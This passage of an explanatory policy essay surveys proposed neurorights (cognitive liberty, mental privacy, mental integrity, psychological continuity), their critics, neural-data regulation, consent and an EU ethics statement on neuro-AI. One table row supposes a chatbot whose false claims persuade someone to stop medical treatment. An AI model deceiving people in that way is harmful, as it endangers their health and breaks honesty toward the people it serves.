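Of the laws compared above, only the EU's AI Act meaningfully restricts covert steering, and only where significant harm is likely. Some ethicists and neuroscientists want to close such gaps with neurorights, which are rights that specifically protect the brain and mind from access, alteration or discrimination. Most opponents share the concern but think existing human rights already cover it or that the brain is the wrong thing to single out.

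### Three proposals

Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, proposed four rights. The last column of the table gives an example of what each might forbid.

| Right | What it would protect | What it might forbid that the law now often allows |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty | The freedom to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology | A railway making a fatigue headset a condition of a driver's job |
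| Mental privacy | Brain activity itself, including signals a person does not control, as well as recordings of it | Selling EEG recordings without consent in most American states |
| Mental integrity | Freedom from unauthorised changes to neural processes that cause harm | An army stimulating a soldier's brain without real consent |
| Psychological continuity | Habitual thoughts, preferences and choices, against unconsented change | An advert that shifts Anna's taste in drinks through cues she cannot notice |

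The right to psychological continuity matters most for preferences, because an act can breach it without doing harm. Ienca and Andorno apply it to adverts that use cues people cannot consciously perceive. The AI Act would probably allow such an advert for a fizzy drink. But a viewer who claimed a breach of the right would have to prove that the advert had changed what they wanted, and nobody appears to have published such evidence for adverts tuned to brain responses.

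*Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection* lists five rights that Yuste and the Neurorights Foundation have promoted: free will, personal identity, mental privacy, protection from bias, and fair access to technology that enhances the mind. Unlike the others, fair access would forbid little, but it could oblige governments to distribute devices that improve memory or attention. Protection from bias could apply to a decoder that misreads older people more often than younger ones, though discrimination law may already cover an employer who uses such a decoder.

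The law professor Nita Farahany prefers one broad right, cognitive liberty, that includes self-determination, freedom of thought and mental privacy. In *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, a 2025 news report, she says this right could also cover technologies that predict a mental state without measuring the brain. Under a right that broad, Anna's company could no longer avoid most of the American rules by replacing its EEG sensor with a heart-rate sensor.

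### Whether existing rights already cover the ground

Bublitz (2022), in *Novel Neurorights*, argues against adopting the Foundation's proposed rights and says that lobbying for them should stop. One reason is rights inflation, the tendency to call everything desirable a human right, which weakens respect for human rights in general. Bublitz would develop existing rights instead.

Ienca and Andorno answered this objection in advance, using criteria from the international lawyer Philip Alston. He holds that a new right should reflect an important social value, add to existing rights without merely repeating them, be able to win very wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create definite duties. Ienca and Andorno believe their four proposed rights meet these criteria. Bublitz finds that none of the Foundation's five proposed rights meets the quality criteria debated in the field.

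Whether neurorights repeat existing rights depends largely on freedom of thought. *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation* reports the view that in Europe this right, together with the right to respect for private life, already protects people against brain-reading. A state may restrict the right to private life to prevent crime, if the restriction is proportionate, but it may never restrict the inner part of freedom of thought. If police wanted to scan an unwilling suspect's brain, a court could weigh the scan against the crime if it treated the scan as a matter of private life, but would have to forbid it if it treated the scan as an intrusion on thought.

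A new right to mental privacy could protect people less than a strong reading of an existing one. The ethicist Paul Root Wolpe wants an absolute ban on probing an unwilling person's mind, even with a court order. Ienca and Andorno see initial grounds for allowing scans under a warrant in cases of serious crime, but worry about forced self-incrimination. The European Court of Human Rights lets states compel evidence that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as blood, but protects people from having to answer questions. A suspect's brain response to a picture of a murder weapon resembles both, because it is involuntary but reveals a memory. Ienca and Andorno leave the question open. According to *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law*, existing rights do not prohibit every such scan, so a new right that allowed warrants might change little.

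Supporters of new rights can reply that freedom of thought has been of little practical use. In *The Autonomous Mind*, McCarthy-Jones (2019) acknowledges that the right is undeveloped and that people seldom invoke it. The paper divides it into rights not to reveal one's thoughts, not to be penalised for them, and not to have them manipulated. Defined this way, the right could cover both the label on Anna and the adverts chosen to influence her. But human rights law mainly binds states, so legislatures would still have to apply the right to companies.

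Genetics also provides a precedent for new rights, since advances in the field led to a right not to know one's own genetic information, which a 1997 declaration recognises. Chile's experience with neurorights is harder to interpret because Girardi won his case two years after the constitutional amendment, but the court also relied on the ordinary rule that research requires express consent. *Neurorights in the Constitution* quotes critics who call the Chilean reforms vague and premature.

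The two sides have since moved closer. The Neurorights Foundation once reviewed seven human rights treaties and concluded that protecting brain data required amendments or new rights. According to *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, it has now removed its call for new human rights from its website. Ienca says he is agnostic about whether to add new rights or reinterpret existing ones. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe prioritize enforcing existing law and would add specific safeguards where appropriate.

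The one serious weakness of reinterpretation is that courts develop a right when someone brings a case, and Anna is unlikely to sue over a label she doesn't know exists. This is a reason to legally require companies to disclose their inferences, whether or not anyone adds a right to a treaty.

### What "mental integrity" could mean in court

*The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025) compares three definitions of mental integrity. The first protects control over one's own mind, the second protects against direct and harmful interference, and the third against significant interference. The table applies a literal reading of each to four cases.

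| Case | Control | Direct and harmful | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker alters a patient's brain stimulator and causes depression | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Neurofeedback makes volunteers like a face more without their knowing | Breach | No breach, because there is no harm | Arguable |
| A chatbot's false claims persuade someone to stop medical treatment | Probably a breach | No breach, because it acts through words | Probably a breach |
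| A jingle stays in someone's head all day | Breach | No breach | No breach |

Ligthart rejects the first two definitions and proposes the third, under which directness and harm help decide whether an interference is justified, rather than whether it counts as one. Ienca and Andorno's definition is close to the second, since it requires direct manipulation of neural signals, a lack of consent, and harm. It is the easiest to enforce, but it does not cover the chatbot.

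Judges already work with words like "significant", so vagueness alone is not a decisive objection, but companies would still find it hard to predict which products were illegal. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* points out that some of what people mean by control over their minds is ordinary privacy. Legislators could avoid some of this uncertainty by forbidding particular harmful uses of neural data, such as manipulating people or denying them insurance or a job, without defining mental integrity.

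### Neural data or mental data

The case for treating neural data as special rests mainly on how little control people have over it. *Mental privacy*, a 2025 article, stresses that brain signals include subconscious and involuntary activity, and argues that if thought is inviolable, the data used to infer it should be too. Ienca and Andorno add that brain information is hard to separate from the neural activity that produces it. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) also consider it important that researchers and clinicians have historically collected such data under strict rules.

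Bublitz uses the term "neuroexceptionalism" for the general tendency to treat the brain as a special case. Heart rate and pupil size are involuntary, as brain signals are. A principle that made anything used to infer thought inviolable would also protect diaries, shopping lists and every message on a person's phone.

The decoding experiments support special protection for some recordings more than others. Speech implants can pick up words that a person silently rehearses and never meant to share, which no message or purchase would reveal. EEG reveals much less about preferences. In the supermarket experiment, even the program that found the most purchases was only slightly better than guessing, so a chatbot user who writes "I can't stand diet drinks" reveals more about their preferences than the EEG recordings did.

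The health information in EEG may be a better reason to protect it than the preferences it reveals. *U.S. public perceptions of the sensitivity of brain data* (Huang, Paul and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment that detected alcohol use disorder from public EEG recordings with 96 per cent precision, meaning that 96 per cent of the people flagged had the disorder. That figure depends on how common the disorder was in the test group. If half the group had it, precision would fall to about 73 per cent in a population where one person in ten did. This would still be far more revealing than the purchase predictions, provided that the program detected the disorder and not a difference in how the two groups were recorded.

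In *Beyond neural data*, Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) propose a middle position. They would protect "cognitive biometric data", meaning neural data and any other data from body sensors that could be used to infer a mental state. This would cover Anna's heart rate and eye movements as well as her EEG. They acknowledge that the category is broad, but argue that biometric identification laws face similar ambiguities and that regulators can issue guidance on unclear cases. Their definition leaves out her messages to a chatbot. The broader category of mental data, meaning any data from which a mental state can be inferred, would include them, but also nearly everything else a company knows about her.

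Another option is to regulate what a company does with data, whatever its source. Muñoz, who helped to argue Girardi's case, recommends this in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026). The choice of trigger changes which companies a law covers:

| What triggers protection | Anna's EEG, kept but not yet analysed | A pedometer that also records heart rate | A chatbot that infers her tastes |
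|---|---|---|---|
| The data come from the nervous system | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The data come from a body sensor and could reveal a mental state | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| The company infers a mental state | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

A law based on use fits the evidence best, because it covers the chatbot and excludes the pedometer. But it doesn't protect stored EEG until someone uses it, and outsiders often cannot see how companies use data. Interaxon's customers learned only after journalists investigated that the company had trained a model on their recordings. A sensible law would therefore limit collecting and keeping raw neural recordings, and separately limit inferring mental states from any source.

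### Medicine and research

Strict rules could also stop useful work. Most of the neuroscientists quoted in *Towards an understanding of global brain data governance* had not heard of neurorights, and some feared that such rights would prevent them from collecting brain data. Muñoz warns that differing state definitions already make it harder for institutions to share data. A rule requiring fresh consent for every new analysis would burden a hospital studying epilepsy as much as a company selling adverts, and the hospital might be unable to reach former patients to ask them.

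The proposed rights would not outlaw treatments that change the mind with the patient's consent. Ienca and Andorno cite a study in which more than half of patients with deep-brain stimulation said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. An adult can accept that risk, but the case is harder when a child's personality changes in a disturbing way and the parents insist on keeping the device because it controls the symptoms. Ienca and Andorno suggest that the parents could then be violating the child's psychological continuity.

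Mass General Brigham's *Protecting brain data* describes an article by Young and colleagues, who warn that neural data are often more sensitive and harder to de-identify than other health information. They want clinicians to adopt careful practices now, while formal rules are still developing.

### What consent can carry

Consent works best when a person knows what will happen. A volunteer who agrees to an hour in a scanner can picture the hour, but not what later models will infer from the recordings. Asking the volunteer again before each new inference would solve this in principle, and Magee and colleagues recommend consent that people can change as their preferences evolve. But if five companies held the recordings and each added one inference a month, the volunteer would face 60 requests a year and would probably approve most of them without reading them.

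People also need a real option to refuse to share their neural data. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* warns that treating this data as property could make handing it over a normal condition of employment, insurance or services. It suggests that legislatures restrict such conditions and let people challenge consequential inferences. Levin (2023) objects more generally to defining privacy as individual control, because this makes each customer responsible for managing risks that the company created.

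Consent can also weaken with time. The 2026 article *Consent in flux* examines people whose implants have become part of how they think and act. A patient who freely chose the device may later be unable to imagine living without it, which makes continuing to use it a different choice from the original one.

Consent is still necessary. Nobody should record Anna's brain without asking her, and rules that ignored her wishes would also override people who want to share their data. Consent protects her reasonably well when she can understand the recording and its use, but poorly against uses that nobody has invented yet.

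### Alternatives to consent

The table compares five protections, using Anna's case. The last column covers an advert that a company tuned on a simulated brain, without recording her.

| Protection | Selling the label "likes sweet drinks" | Choosing adverts from her EEG | Choosing adverts from her chats | Adverts tuned on a simulated brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate consent for each use | Needs her permission | Needs her permission | Only if the law covers chats | No effect |
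| Ban on brain-based advertising | Stops it if the ban covers sales to advertisers | Stops it | No effect | Depends on the wording |
| Duty of loyalty | Probably stops it | Stops it if it works against her | Stops it if it works against her | No effect if the advertiser has no relationship with her |
| Processing on her own device | No effect if the label can leave the device | No effect | No effect | No effect |
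| Limit on inferring preferences | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the limit covers every source | No effect |

A ban is easiest to enforce when it covers a narrow use. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), the UN Secretary-General's report calls for a prohibition on coercive and abusive applications, but legislators would have to decide much of what those words cover. A ban on compelled brain tests in court would be clear, while a ban on "manipulative" adverts would again raise the problem of defining manipulation.

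A duty of loyalty would require a company to act in its users' interests, roughly as a doctor must act in a patient's. Its advantage is that it would cover inferences nobody foresaw. It would forbid an app from keeping listeners sad to make them listen longer. But courts would have to decide what Anna's interests are, and a company could argue that adverts she enjoys serve her interests because they fund her free music.

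Magee and colleagues recommend processing raw data on the user's own device, or encrypting it so that the company cannot read it. This would protect well against data breaches and against companies reanalysing old recordings. It would not stop steering, because the earphones could infer Anna's reaction and choose the next advert without sending anything to a server. Huang and colleagues similarly conclude that if companies move to local processing, policy should concentrate on which inferences are permissible.

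Limits on inference address the problem most directly and are probably the hardest to check. A company could forbid its staff to label anyone "sad" while training a model to predict what keeps people listening, and the model might learn to detect sadness without ever naming it. An inspector would have to test what the system does, not just read its list of labels. A draft outline from the Council of Europe has headings for inferences and for limits for marketing and law enforcement, but no text under them.

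Some campaigners would give groups as well as individuals a say over neural data. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) proposes ways for patient communities to govern it as a shared resource. It also recommends letting people take their trained neural profiles with them when they change devices. A patient group could negotiate terms that no single patient could, but some members would disagree with the group's decisions.

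### The European ethics statement

None of these protections reliably covers the last column of the table. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, addressed a similar gap in its statement of 8 September 2026, *Governing neuro-AI* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). *Governing neuro-AI* argues that protecting individuals' data is too narrow a goal and asks governments to consider whole "neuro-AI infrastructures", meaning the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect and reuse brain data.

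The argument is strongest for models trained on many people, because one person's withdrawal hardly changes them. Rules for the model's developer could protect people who never contributed a recording, which Anna's right to withdraw hers cannot do. The group also warns that these systems could personalise influence and shape thinking through continuous feedback. Published experiments offer limited support for this warning, since no closed loop has yet changed a lasting preference. The statement acknowledges that capabilities are uneven and says governance should be proportionate to present abilities and plausible future ones.

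Its five recommendations, in the summary by ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), are to:

- strengthen EU data protection for neurodata and the inferences drawn from it;
- support the responsible development of brain foundation models;
- protect people from disproportionate control where others use neurodata or inferences in consequential decisions;
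- build public-interest capacity in Europe to govern these infrastructures;
- assess whether existing EU rules fit neuro-AI systems.

The first recommendation still depends on data protection, and the last is for a review rather than a specific law. The statement therefore leaves open the hardest choice, which is deciding what uses to forbid. Searches found no published response to the statement by early December 2026.

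The OECD paper published a month later covered 16 neurotechnology firms. The lawyer Jared Genser told LaCasse that the firms reported dealing with medical device regulators but hardly at all with data protection authorities. An OECD analyst also said that one set of rules was unlikely to suit all the firms, because they collect and use data so differently. A wider approach would have to bring the various regulators together before it could govern the whole system.

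### What people say they want protected

Huang and colleagues analysed 1,450 American responses to a December 2017 survey. Respondents rated 33 kinds of information from 1 (not at all sensitive) to 4 (very sensitive).

| Information | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Social security number | 3.86 |
| Thoughts in one's mind | 3.44 |
| Credit score | 3.44 |
| Emotions | 3.18 |
| Brainwave readout | 3.17 |
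| Online search history | 3.07 |
| Purchasing habits | 2.58 |
| Political views | 2.50 |
| Media preferences | 2.34 |

People rated their tastes and purchases, which Anna's company wants to know, among the least sensitive items. They rated a brainwave readout as much more sensitive. They may object to the source or fear what else the brainwaves contain. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to ask about the same fact obtained in different ways, such as a preference for sweet drinks learned from EEG or from receipts.

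The survey has other limits. The researchers discarded 1,126 of the 2,576 responses, and the remaining sample had a higher share of college graduates than the population. They also asked about "real-time and accurate" details of people's emotions, which current devices cannot provide. Opinions may have changed since 2017, when few people had encountered consumer neurotechnology.

Patients seem more willing to share. In *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships*, 13 of 16 patients and research participants supported sharing neural data with companies, and 12 supported sharing with government agencies. Eleven had few or no concerns as long as the data stayed private and served research or care. These 16 people had already chosen treatment or research, so they cannot represent headphone buyers, but their answers suggest that the purpose of sharing matters to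 them as much as the data.

In November 2026, volunteers in brain-implant trials, led by Ian Burkhart, published their own guidelines. According to Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, they want researchers to pay volunteers, protect their brain data and maintain implants after trials end. The neurorights debate has addressed part of the last demand. *Consent in flux* describes Cassinadri and Ienca's argument that removing an implant against the user's will violates mental integrity and psychological continuity. The volunteers are asking for more, because an implant can also stop working if nobody maintains it.
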